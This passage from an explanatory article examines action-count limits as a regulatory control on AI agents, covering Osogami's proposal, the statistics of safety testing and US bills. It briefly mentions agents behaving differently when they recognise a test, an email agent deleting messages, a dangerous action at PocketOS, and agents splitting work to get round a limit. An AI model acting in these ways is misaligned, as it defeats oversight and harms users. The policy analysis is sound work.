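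Before raising the limit from T actions to T + 1, regulators would need strong evidence that all sequences of T actions carry very low risk. Developers would submit a list of permitted actions, a limit on how many the agent may take alone, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The count could include only actions that affect something outside the agent, not internal steps such as generating a word.

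Getting evidence that an agent is safe is the hardest part. With ten possible actions, there are 100,000 sequences of five actions and a million of six, so regulators can test only a sample of longer sequences. To be 95% confident that fewer than one run in 10,000 ends in disaster, they would need about 30,000 independent runs without a disaster. Even then, the result would apply only to conditions like those in the tests, and a capable agent might behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

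A limit on the number of actions can still reduce the harm from ordinary failures. If the program around Yue's email agent had made it stop and ask after 20 deletions, she would have lost at most 20 messages before it asked, whether or not the agent remembered her instruction. Osogami suggests that an agent could count its own actions and shut itself down, but a separate program is more reliable because it does not depend on the agent's policy. A single dangerous action, like the one at PocketOS, still needs its own controls.

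Agents can also get around a limit on their actions by dividing the work. Ten agents limited to 20 actions each can take 200 between them. Osogami proposes counting their joint actions as one connected graph, but has no solution for agents that end up working together by chance.

American lawmakers are concentrating on the models themselves. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a regulator to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Such a regulator could also examine limits on how long an agent may run alone. A limit would protect people only if someone checked what the agent had done before letting it continue, since approving every request unread would let the agent keep running unchecked.
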